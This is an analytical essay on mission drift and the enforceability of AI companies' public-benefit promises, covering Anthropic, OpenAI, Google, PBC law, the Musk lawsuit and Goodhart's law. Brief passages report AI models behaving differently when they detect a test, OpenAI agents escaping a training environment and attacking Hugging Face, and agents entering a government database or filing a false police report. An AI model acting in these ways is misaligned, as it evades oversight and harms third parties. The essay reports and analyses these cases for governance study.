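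Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to Anthropic's board on such a release. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general allows a safety committee of the nonprofit to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI has the longer record of drift, but on paper it also has the more explicit safeguard, which comes from this agreement rather than its mission statement.

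Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, does not expect the Trust to be a key part of Anthropic's governance as a public company, because it has no authority over daily decisions. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him and a former employee who doubted that the Trust had "any meaningful power". The Trust could replace directors who ignored its concerns, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one launch, and it might come too late.

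Sharma suggests that companies work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost them. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, which puts costs at about $17.6 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover more than seven such quarters without any revenue, so it could clearly afford a single delay.

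Anthropic's directors may be free to put the mission first in any one decision, but a lasting slowdown would be harder. According to the amended filing, the company has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if it grows quickly and stays commercially successful for years.

### What Anthropic reports about its mission

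American public companies publish their financial results every quarter, while Anthropic plans to report on its public benefit once a year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with comments from the Trust, but Anthropic set the criteria and assessed itself. The experts who spoke to Ortutay were referring to this leeway.

The five headings of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describe a future world more than they describe the company. On the report's web page, Anthropic explains one heading as "Democracies hold the lead in AI", and another is about AI's benefits reaching people everywhere. Anthropic can help bring these about, but so can governments and rival companies. The world might therefore improve even in a year when Anthropic behaved badly, or get worse despite its good behavior. It is also debatable whether a lead for democracies benefits all of humanity, but it would suit an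 American company with Chinese competitors.

The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, finds that Anthropic writes rules for itself and explains its decisions well, but is weaker at monitoring how well it follows those rules. He bases this partly on Anthropic's own warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every use of them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code. Even people inside the company may therefore find it hard to judge whether Anthropic is developing AI "responsibly".

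### A fund that grows with the share price

In October 2026 Anthropic announced plans to commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

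At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion. If that valuation were also the baseline, and it rose 50% and the board decided to add the extra shares, the fund would hold 7% of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about a fifth of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. Three days after the announcement, the company had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money.

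The fund makes Anthropic's old claim that profits and social benefit go together partly true, since a higher share price means more money to give away. But it also gives people who care about the mission a new reason to watch the share price. The fund's value doesn't account for any harm Anthropic does in earning it. For example, a product that replaced a million office workers could raise the share price and the amount of money available to help those workers, but only the increase in available money would look like progress on the mission.

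The fund is also less independent than a separate charity would be, because it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this gives it more flexibility between different forms of giving. That may well be useful in a crisis, but it means Anthropic still decides what benefits the public.

### Revenue that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's founders open the prospectus with a letter about a model they held back until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis cites the company's decision in the spring of 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release and offer it only to selected organisations. Holding back a model counts against the simple claim that the measured goal always wins, because Anthropic could estimate the lost sales but nobody could count the attacks that the delay prevented.

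However, the danger was unusually concrete. Anthropic worried that the model would help hackers break into computer systems, which would have harmed both the victims and Anthropic's reputation. The case shows that Anthropic will give up revenue to avoid a specific, near-term harm that it can test for. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do for "the long-term benefit of humanity" when the harm is gradual or hard to trace, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

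Anthropic has also promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Gadinis contrasts this with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which relies heavily on advertising and so earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot. Anthropic's biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for a model they can trust, so the promise costs Anthropic less than it would a company with mostly individual users.

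Still, the promise to keep advertisements out of Claude is the kind of restriction that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for an activity that competes with an unmeasured task. Outsiders can easily check whether Claude carries advertisements. Without advertisements, Anthropic's staff have less reason to judge the product by how long people spend talking to it. The promise may protect users even if the company made it mainly for commercial reasons.

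In the third case, Anthropic clashed with the US government when it refused to give up a policy that prohibits the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is better evidence of commitment than the advertising pledge, because the government is both a customer and a regulator, and a company that cared only about revenue would be wary of angering it. But Gadinis's point about trust still applies. Some business customers and many employees may prefer a company that keeps its word under pressure, so the refusal could have offset some of the harm it did to the business.

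### Where critics think money won

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. They disagree partly about whether Anthropic should slow down by itself. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that it believes other measures to control the pace of AI development have to apply to the whole industry.

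If Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals could take its customers and set the industry's standards. But Anthropic and each of its rivals can make this argument every year. It would be more persuasive if Anthropic said in advance how many rivals would have to slow down before it did too.

Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Gadinis emphasises the founders' pride, in the same document, in the revenue they gave up. Both can be right because the founders' letter describes a past sacrifice, while the rest of the filing has to attract investors, who would bear the cost of the next sacrifice.

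Amodei answered the doubts on the day the shares began trading. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado whom Tangermann quotes, thinks outsiders can do little but decide whether to believe such assurances. She said that only the founders and the Trust have real power over the company.

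### Google's motto and its AI principles

Google made a similar appeal to trust when it went public in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included the motto "Don't be evil" in their letter to investors and said they would forgo some short-term gains to do good in the world. They also kept control of the company through shares with ten votes each. Google therefore went public with a vague promise and founders whom investors could not remove, as Anthropic has now done.

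Google lacked a trust or a legal duty to balance profit against the public good. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding and that critics have accused the company of abandoning it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation "a bigger deal" than the motto and suggested that some investors might value its shares less because of it. A lower valuation would mean that those investors expected the status to cost them money.

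"Don't be evil" was so ambiguous that critics could never prove a breach. Google made a more definite commitment in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that named four kinds of work Google would not pursue. One was weapons, and another was surveillance that violated international norms.

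Google removed the list in February 2025. The revised principles instead call for developing AI where its likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, explained the change by saying that global competition for leadership in AI was growing and that democracies should lead in AI. They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on national security.

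The change replaced a list that outsiders could check with a judgement that Google makes for itself. If the 2018 list was part of Google's mission, the change is good evidence of mission drift. The cause is less clear. Google's leaders may have sincerely changed their minds about defence, or they may have wanted the money from defence contracts, and an outsider would expect the same announcement in either case.

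Google removed its list of specific promises after more than six years, while the broad promise to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" survived 2025 unchanged. OpenAI's broad mission likewise outlasted its limit on investors' profits. The survival of a vague promise means little, because it rarely restricts what a company does and so nobody needs to remove it. A company that wants to break a specific promise has to withdraw it in public or risk being caught. When Google removed its list, critics had a date and a text to point to.

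Google and Anthropic therefore made different choices about military work, even though both say they want democracies to lead in AI. Google dropped its general ban on weapons, while Anthropic kept a narrower ban on fully autonomous weapons during a dispute with the government. This difference suggests that equally vague missions don't lead directly to the same behaviour.

The difference doesn't prove that the Trust works, though. Anthropic's founders still run the company and chose much of its culture, while Page and Brin stopped running Google years before 2025. Anthropic is also younger and depends more on its reputation for caution. Crediting the Trust would require a decision in which the trustees or their directors disagreed with management and prevailed.

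### Can three companies support Lévesque's conclusion?

Lévesque asks whether the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affect what they do. She compares the companies with one another and over time, since OpenAI has changed its structure twice. She writes that all three start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She then discusses legal ways to enforce their missions.

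Her main explanation is the need for capital, and she notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite revenue of $33.2 billion. This explanation fits OpenAI's history well but Google's less well, because Alphabet was already one of the most profitable companies in the world when Google dropped its ban on weapons work. A company that doesn't need outside investors may still drift because of competition or its leaders' preferences.

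Taken literally, Lévesque's conclusion is too strong. One decision in which a company put its mission before its finances would refute it, and Anthropic's delay of Mythos and its dispute with the government are both plausible examples. She could answer that these decisions helped Anthropic's reputation and so served its financial interest in the long run. But almost any good deed can help a company's reputation, and if every such case counts as financial, no evidence could show that a company had put its mission first.

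A fairer test would be what the company's leaders expected when they made the decision. If they thought caution would cost more than it earned and chose it anyway, they put the mission first, even if the decision later proved profitable. Minutes and forecasts from the time could show this. A founders' letter written for investors months later is weaker evidence, because the founders already know how things turned out and want to sell shares.

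With only three companies to compare, it is hard to tell whether legal structure matters. If it made no difference and each company independently had an even chance of putting money first overall, all three would still do so one time in eight. The companies also have different founders, customers and histories, so a difference between two of them could have several causes. Comparing OpenAI with itself over time avoids some of these problems, but it changed its structure when it needed more capital, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

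Lévesque's report appeared on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, so she could not draw on any decision the company made under pressure from public shareholders. Her conclusion is well supported for OpenAI's main changes of direction and plausible for Google's, but for Anthropic it is closer to a prediction.

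## Can anyone enforce a promise to benefit humanity?

Almost nobody outside an AI company can enforce its promise to benefit humanity. Anyone who tries needs standing (the legal right to bring the claim to court), proof that the company broke its promise, and a remedy that a judge can order. State attorneys general have standing against charities, and some stockholders have it against public benefit corporations (PBCs), but a vague mission makes a breach very hard to prove. Narrower promises, such as a rule about who may sit on a board, are much easier to enforce.

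### Why courts want a definite purpose

Ann Cracherode left the rest of her personal property to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives challenged the gift, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) Sir William Grant ruled that it failed. Lord Eldon upheld his decision in 1805. The bishop did not claim the money for himself, but almost any generous act would have fitted the words, so a court could not have told whether he was carrying out the trust or breaking it. Grant held that a trust needs "somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance", and Cracherode's had no such person.

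Charities are an exception. A gift "for the poor" names no particular person, and people can argue about who is poor, but English courts let such gifts stand because the attorney general could enforce them for the public. If the donor left the details open, a court could approve a plan to fill them in. But every permitted use had to be charitable in the legal sense. Cracherode's gift failed this test because it allowed uses that were liberal but not charitable, such as a present to a wealthy friend.

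American law kept the exception. Under the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of that law, charitable purposes include research, education and other purposes that benefit the community, and there is "no fixed standard" for deciding which qualify.

The phrase "benefit humanity" is about as open-ended as "benevolence and liberality", so the legal force of a promise to do it depends heavily on who makes the promise. Attorneys general can supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity. No public official has the same role at Anthropic, which is a company with stockholders. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation and states its mission on a website.

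Supervision by an attorney general is limited because one office has to watch a great many charities. In 1964 the California Supreme Court allowed some trustees of a medical college to sue as well, partly because it thought relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. But the court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, so it did not give the general public the same right.

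### What Delaware asks of a PBC

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation to identify at least one "specific" public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. The specificity requirement is loose, since Anthropic's certificate names the long-term benefit of humanity.

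The statute does not specify how much weight directors should give this benefit when they balance it against the interests of stockholders and of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

At least every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement about the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, objects that Delaware does not require measurable standards, an independent assessment or publication. The statute does require standards, but the board chooses them, so his objection is mostly right. A company can promise more, such as yearly public reports, in its certificate or bylaws.

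Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock market debut therefore greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue over its mission. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, while a few wealthy employees could together own $2 million in shares. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, which would have been worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

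Someone harmed by an AI company cannot bring this claim unless they also own enough shares. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the mission. He said the PBC form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Stockholders who do sue must also overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Delaware applies this rule to a PBC's balancing decisions too. The rule protects directors who were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. Under the statute, owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict of interest.

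If Anthropic's board read a careful memo about a new model's risks and then released the model two months early, a court would not judge whether waiting would have been better for humanity. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, says Delaware courts check only that the board considered the public benefit, "not whether it weighed it correctly".

This deference also protects a board that gives up profit. If Anthropic delayed the same model for a year, stockholders who lost money would struggle to win a lawsuit. However, according to the Harvard chapter, some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors much of this freedom.

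Judges also have a good reason to hold back. A judge who overruled a release date would have to decide for herself what benefits humanity, and she would have no better guide to that than Grant had to benevolence.

### Vague charters and an easy exit

In 2021, the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied the charters of the most economically important PBCs. They found that most of the purpose statements were too vague and aspirational to be legally significant. They also found that the PBC form requires a stated social purpose but otherwise leaves control with shareholders, much as an ordinary corporation does.

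Two of Variant's examples show how little some of these charters rule out. Veeva, a software company, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Vital Farms, which sells eggs, names six benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers" and making a profit, so its board could hardly breach the charter by putting profit first.

According to the Harvard chapter, there have been very few public lawsuits against directors over a company's purpose. This is weak evidence that PBCs generally keep their promises, because stockholders have little reason to bring a case they expect to lose, especially when winning it might lower the value of their shares.

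A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups* reports that its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact" on society and the environment. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change attracted so little attention that CNBC reported it only in August 2025. A month earlier, Marquis still cited xAI as an example of a PBC that behaved badly.

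Delaware once required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a company's decision to stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, a simple majority has been enough unless the company's certificate requires more. A precise mission in the certificate would therefore bind the board only as long as shareholders with enough votes wanted to keep it.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk's case came closer than any other to testing whether an AI company's founding mission is binding. He claimed that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a closed-source, profit-seeking business. To prove that the trust existed, he had to show that he intended to create it, that it held property and that it had a charitable purpose.

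In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk had emails, but Courthouse News reports that she found no contract or gift document setting out terms. But Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* quotes her as writing that, if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

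That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to rule in its favour without a trial. It argued that every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's public statements about its mission, so those statements cannot give one donor a special right to sue. On this view, Musk needed a restriction attached to his own gifts, but his lawyers had pointed only to commitments that OpenAI had made to everyone in its certificate, Charter and other public documents. OpenAI said that enforcing its mission was the job of the attorney general, who had turned down Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf.

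Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found that Musk had standing as a donor, citing a modern trend toward recognising donor standing. She also rejected the idea that a donor must add conditions beyond the organisation's mission to create a trust. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create one, even though the hospital already does research.

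But in the order, the judge did not find that a promise to benefit humanity was definite enough to bind OpenAI. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found only a real dispute about whether he had done so, which was enough for a trial. Both terms are far more definite than the mission, because a court can check a company's legal form and whether it has published its code. Even so, OpenAI promised in its certificate to seek to open source its technology only "when applicable", which left it some room to refuse.

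The fraud claim also depended on a specific assurance, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. A lie about that would be much easier to detect than a lie about whether AGI will benefit humanity. Altman had written to Musk in September 2017 that he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and OpenAI argued that this merely expressed a feeling. The judge answered that a jury could take such assurances as statements of fact. She cited Brockman's private notes from that November, in which he wrote that if OpenAI changed its form three months later, "then it was a lie".

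The trial settled none of this, because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It reached that verdict in two hours, after three weeks of testimony (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. The jury found that Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the case (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

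Time limits make it especially hard to sue over mission drift. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes two competing timelines. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. When a company changes gradually, the deadline to sue may pass before a donor has enough evidence. A definite promise makes the deadline easier to meet because both sides can usually name the day the company broke it.

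Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, reverse its for-profit status and award hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. These requests were drastic, but a judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed such orders, which she could not sensibly do with an order to benefit humanity.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more than Musk did, without going to trial. They could have challenged OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because it affected a charity's assets. That October, they agreed not to object, on conditions that included the following.

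| Condition | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Read the PBC's certificate |
| Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors do not sit on the PBC's board | Compare the two lists of directors |
| A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model | Read the written power, though this doesn't show whether the committee would use it |
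| The safety committee has enough staff and resources | Count the staff, then decide what "enough" means |
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | Find out why each director voted as she did |

Campaigners critical of OpenAI wrote the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026, having complained to California's attorney general about the board structure that May. The *Report Card* still accepts that OpenAI met the condition about separate directors. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on September 9, some weeks before the deadline. He and Zico Kolter are now the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board.

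The campaigners complain that this meets the minimum requirement "but not the intent". The attorneys general presumably wanted some directors who could judge the PBC without a duty to its investors. Two such directors can object, but the other nine can outvote them. If the attorneys general had wanted an independent majority, they could have asked for six, which would have been just as easy to check.

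It is much harder to judge whether OpenAI gives priority to its mission. The report card says that the company has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's attorney general is investigating the attack. These are serious concerns, but a company can move a closed team's work to another team, and a company that puts safety first can still have an accident. The campaigners and OpenAI could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the mission came first.

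The report card makes a stronger case on conflicts of interest. It says that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A court can ask who owned shares in a supplier, and whether they took part in the decision to sign its contract, without deciding what benefits humanity. Charity law is therefore better at stopping insiders from enriching themselves than at making them pursue a mission well.

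The attorneys general also had unusual leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed their cooperation to satisfy its investors. Now that the restructuring is complete, they would have to sue or threaten to sue. A heavy penalty could lower the value of the foundation's shares in the PBC, and so hurt the charity the attorneys general are supposed to protect.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer an explanation for mission drift that does not depend on vague mission statements. They describe an "amoral drift" in which even shareholders who care about society can end up selling a well-behaved company to an owner who will behave badly.

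Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $100 more than the market price for her shares, and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. She would give up $5,000 to save the river if the decision were hers alone. But her choice has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing is worth an expected 50 cents to her, and she accepts the offer. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, although all of them would have preferred a clean river. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

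The public benefit corporation (PBC) form corrects the mistake about the law. OpenAI and Anthropic are also hard to take over, because OpenAI's foundation appoints the PBC's directors and Anthropic's founders control a majority of votes on general matters. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, but argues that the main danger for them comes from someone other than ordinary shareholders.

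The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who own a share of a company's future profits and can also cripple it by leaving. Startups often create them by paying in shares, because they have little cash and need scarce skills or computing power. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits and controlled the servers OpenAI ran on. The chapter argues that OpenAI's board had protected itself against shareholders, who were barely a threat, but was helpless against its staff and Microsoft when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

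This account fits the events well, but it assumes a motive. Employees may have threatened to leave because they trusted Altman, or because the board had explained so little, and they might have done the same without any shares. The chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. One could test the explanation by checking whether employees with many shares signed the letter demanding Altman's return sooner than those with few.

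Amoral drift is also an alternative explanation to the argument from measurement. If superstakeholders want profit and can force the board to pursue it, a precise mission will not stop them, though it may make the company's departure from that mission easier to see. However, one of Hart and Zingales's remedies, having founders write "clean" provisions into a company's charter, does need precision. A provision against polluting a river works only if it says what counts as pollution.

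The Harvard chapter discusses ways to weaken the superstakeholders' interest in profit. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. The main difficulty is that some dangers could take decades to appear, and few researchers would accept a job that paid them only then. Someone also has to decide how to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted toward commercial goals could choose measures that are easy to meet.

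Alternatively, a company could borrow money to pay people in cash. With one proposed type of bond, it would not have to repay lenders if it met its social goals. With another, a cheap loan would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company. But only lenders who cared about the mission would accept such terms, and they seem unlikely to supply anything close to what OpenAI raises from other investors. The second type would also need a definition of abandoning the mission, and the two sides could argue for years over what that means for a mission like OpenAI's.

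### Using stockholders' rights

Listing on a stock exchange gives critics some new options. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of her report, Lévesque (2026) expects a listing to weaken a company's incentive to put its mission above profit. But she also points to the stricter duties that securities law places on public companies and the chance for shareholder activism.

Under securities law, investors and regulators can take action against a listed company for misleading statements about matters important to investors. If Anthropic told investors that it put every model through a certain safety test but had secretly skipped it, investors and regulators could compare the statement with the records. This gives the company a reason to be honest about its conduct even if nobody can enforce the mission itself.

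The strongest objection to using securities law to enforce a mission is that it works worst on the vaguest promises. American courts often treat broad, optimistic claims as "puffery", statements that a reasonable investor would not rely on. "We work for the long-term benefit of humanity" would probably count as puffery. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public, so a company that neglected its mission and became richer might not have harmed anyone who could sue. Even when the law does apply, a company can often meet its duty by disclosing a problem without fixing it.

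Shareholder activism has a different weakness. Activists could embarrass Anthropic or OpenAI, but they do not have enough votes to replace either board. Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders, many of whom will have bought shares to make money. At OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint the directors after a listing.

Stockholders may achieve more by asking for documents. Delaware lets them inspect certain company records, including board minutes, if they have a proper purpose. Minutes could show what Anthropic's directors expected a delay to cost when they chose it. But companies can resist these requests, and minutes often record a board's decisions with little of the argument behind them.

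### Changing the law, or avoiding the mission

Marquis wants states to rewrite the rules for public benefit corporations. He would make companies put specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie bonuses and promotions to those goals. An AI company would also need an ethics officer with the power to halt a product, and independent experts would audit its yearly public report.

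These changes would make a breach easier to prove, but only stockholders could sue over it unless the law also let more people sue. Companies could also avoid the new rules by moving to another state or by giving up PBC status, as xAI did. Delaware earns a lot of money from incorporating companies, so its legislators have a reason not to drive them away. A law that applied to every large AI developer, whatever its legal form, would avoid this problem, but it would not enforce a company's own mission.

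Four advocacy groups took a similar approach in November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It begins with the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered only days later, then describes other cases in which AI models acted without human control. One agent got into an Australian government health database, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

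Because this claim does not depend on PBC law, the groups can sue Google and Meta as well as the two companies with a public benefit in their certificates, and they do not need to own shares. But private plaintiffs under this statute must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission. The groups could rely on that ruling, though the companies will probably contest it. The groups would then have to show that the companies' conduct was unlawful or unfair. "Unfair" is also vague, but Californian judges have decades of earlier cases to guide them.

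## What happens when organisations try to measure their mission?

An organisation can make its mission easier to check by choosing a number to stand for it. But the number is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to revenue. USAID (the US government's foreign aid agency), Facebook and B Lab (a nonprofit that certifies companies as socially responsible) each adopted such a measure and later changed it. A poor measure can give an organisation false confidence that it is serving its mission, though it may still be better than steering by revenue alone.

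### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart originally remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control what happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. To see how they differ, imagine a company that wants to improve people's health and supplies clinics with an AI assistant.

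Regressional failure occurs when the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so the highest score tends to be partly luck. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its assistant and keeps the one whose patients recover fastest. If luck varies as much as the true differences between versions, a version that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant say only an exact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest failure, because the top-scoring version is still the best choice.

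Extremal failure happens when people push a measure outside the range where it worked. The company might count the minutes of paperwork its assistant saves each doctor. The first 10 minutes saved leave more time for patients, but once the paperwork is gone, further savings have to come out of the consultation. This kind of failure can happen because a rule of thumb was based on too few cases, or because things really do behave differently at the extreme. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

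In causal failure, the measure and the goal are linked, but changing the measure does not change the goal. The company may notice that clinics with healthy patients use the assistant every day, and so order every clinic to do the same. If this is because well-run clinics both adopt new tools and treat patients well, the order will increase use without improving anyone's health. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes her students' grades, which does not improve their learning.

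Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. If the company pays clinics for each patient who recovers within a month, a clinic can earn more by turning away the sickest people. This is a "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Even without a reward, people who know how they will be judged can adapt to the measure for their own reasons.

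*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The categories also leave open how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. An organisation choosing a mission measure should therefore ask how wrong the measure could be in the worst cases, as well as how accurate it is on average.

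### What happens to the parts nobody measures

A mission usually has several parts, and a measure usually leaves some of them out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that pursuing such an incomplete measure can end very badly. The paper is about AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any agent that single-mindedly pursues a fixed target.

In their model, a person cares about L things but gives the agent a target that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The agent then changes the world little by little to raise the target. The model assumes that:

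- more of anything the person cares about is better for her, and more of anything in the target raises it
- all L things draw on shared resources, so that eventually more of one means less of another
- each thing has a minimum below which it cannot fall
- the agent carries on until the target is as high as it can go

If the process settles, everything the target omits ends at its minimum. If something omitted were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the target, so the target would not yet be as high as possible.

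This doesn't yet show that the person is worse off, since the omitted things might matter little or be acceptable even at their lowest levels. A second theorem adds two conditions under which the total value to the person can fall below any level she names. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for her, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each further gain in one thing is worth less and less compared with the losses it causes in the others.

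Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The target includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which takes more work. It leaves out diversity, although this is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is much harder. The table shows one path the site could take if no quantity can fall below zero.

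| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises at every stage. At first the total value rises too, from 16 to 20, so anyone who reviewed the target then would have good reason to keep it. But by the end, the site is worse than it was at the start.

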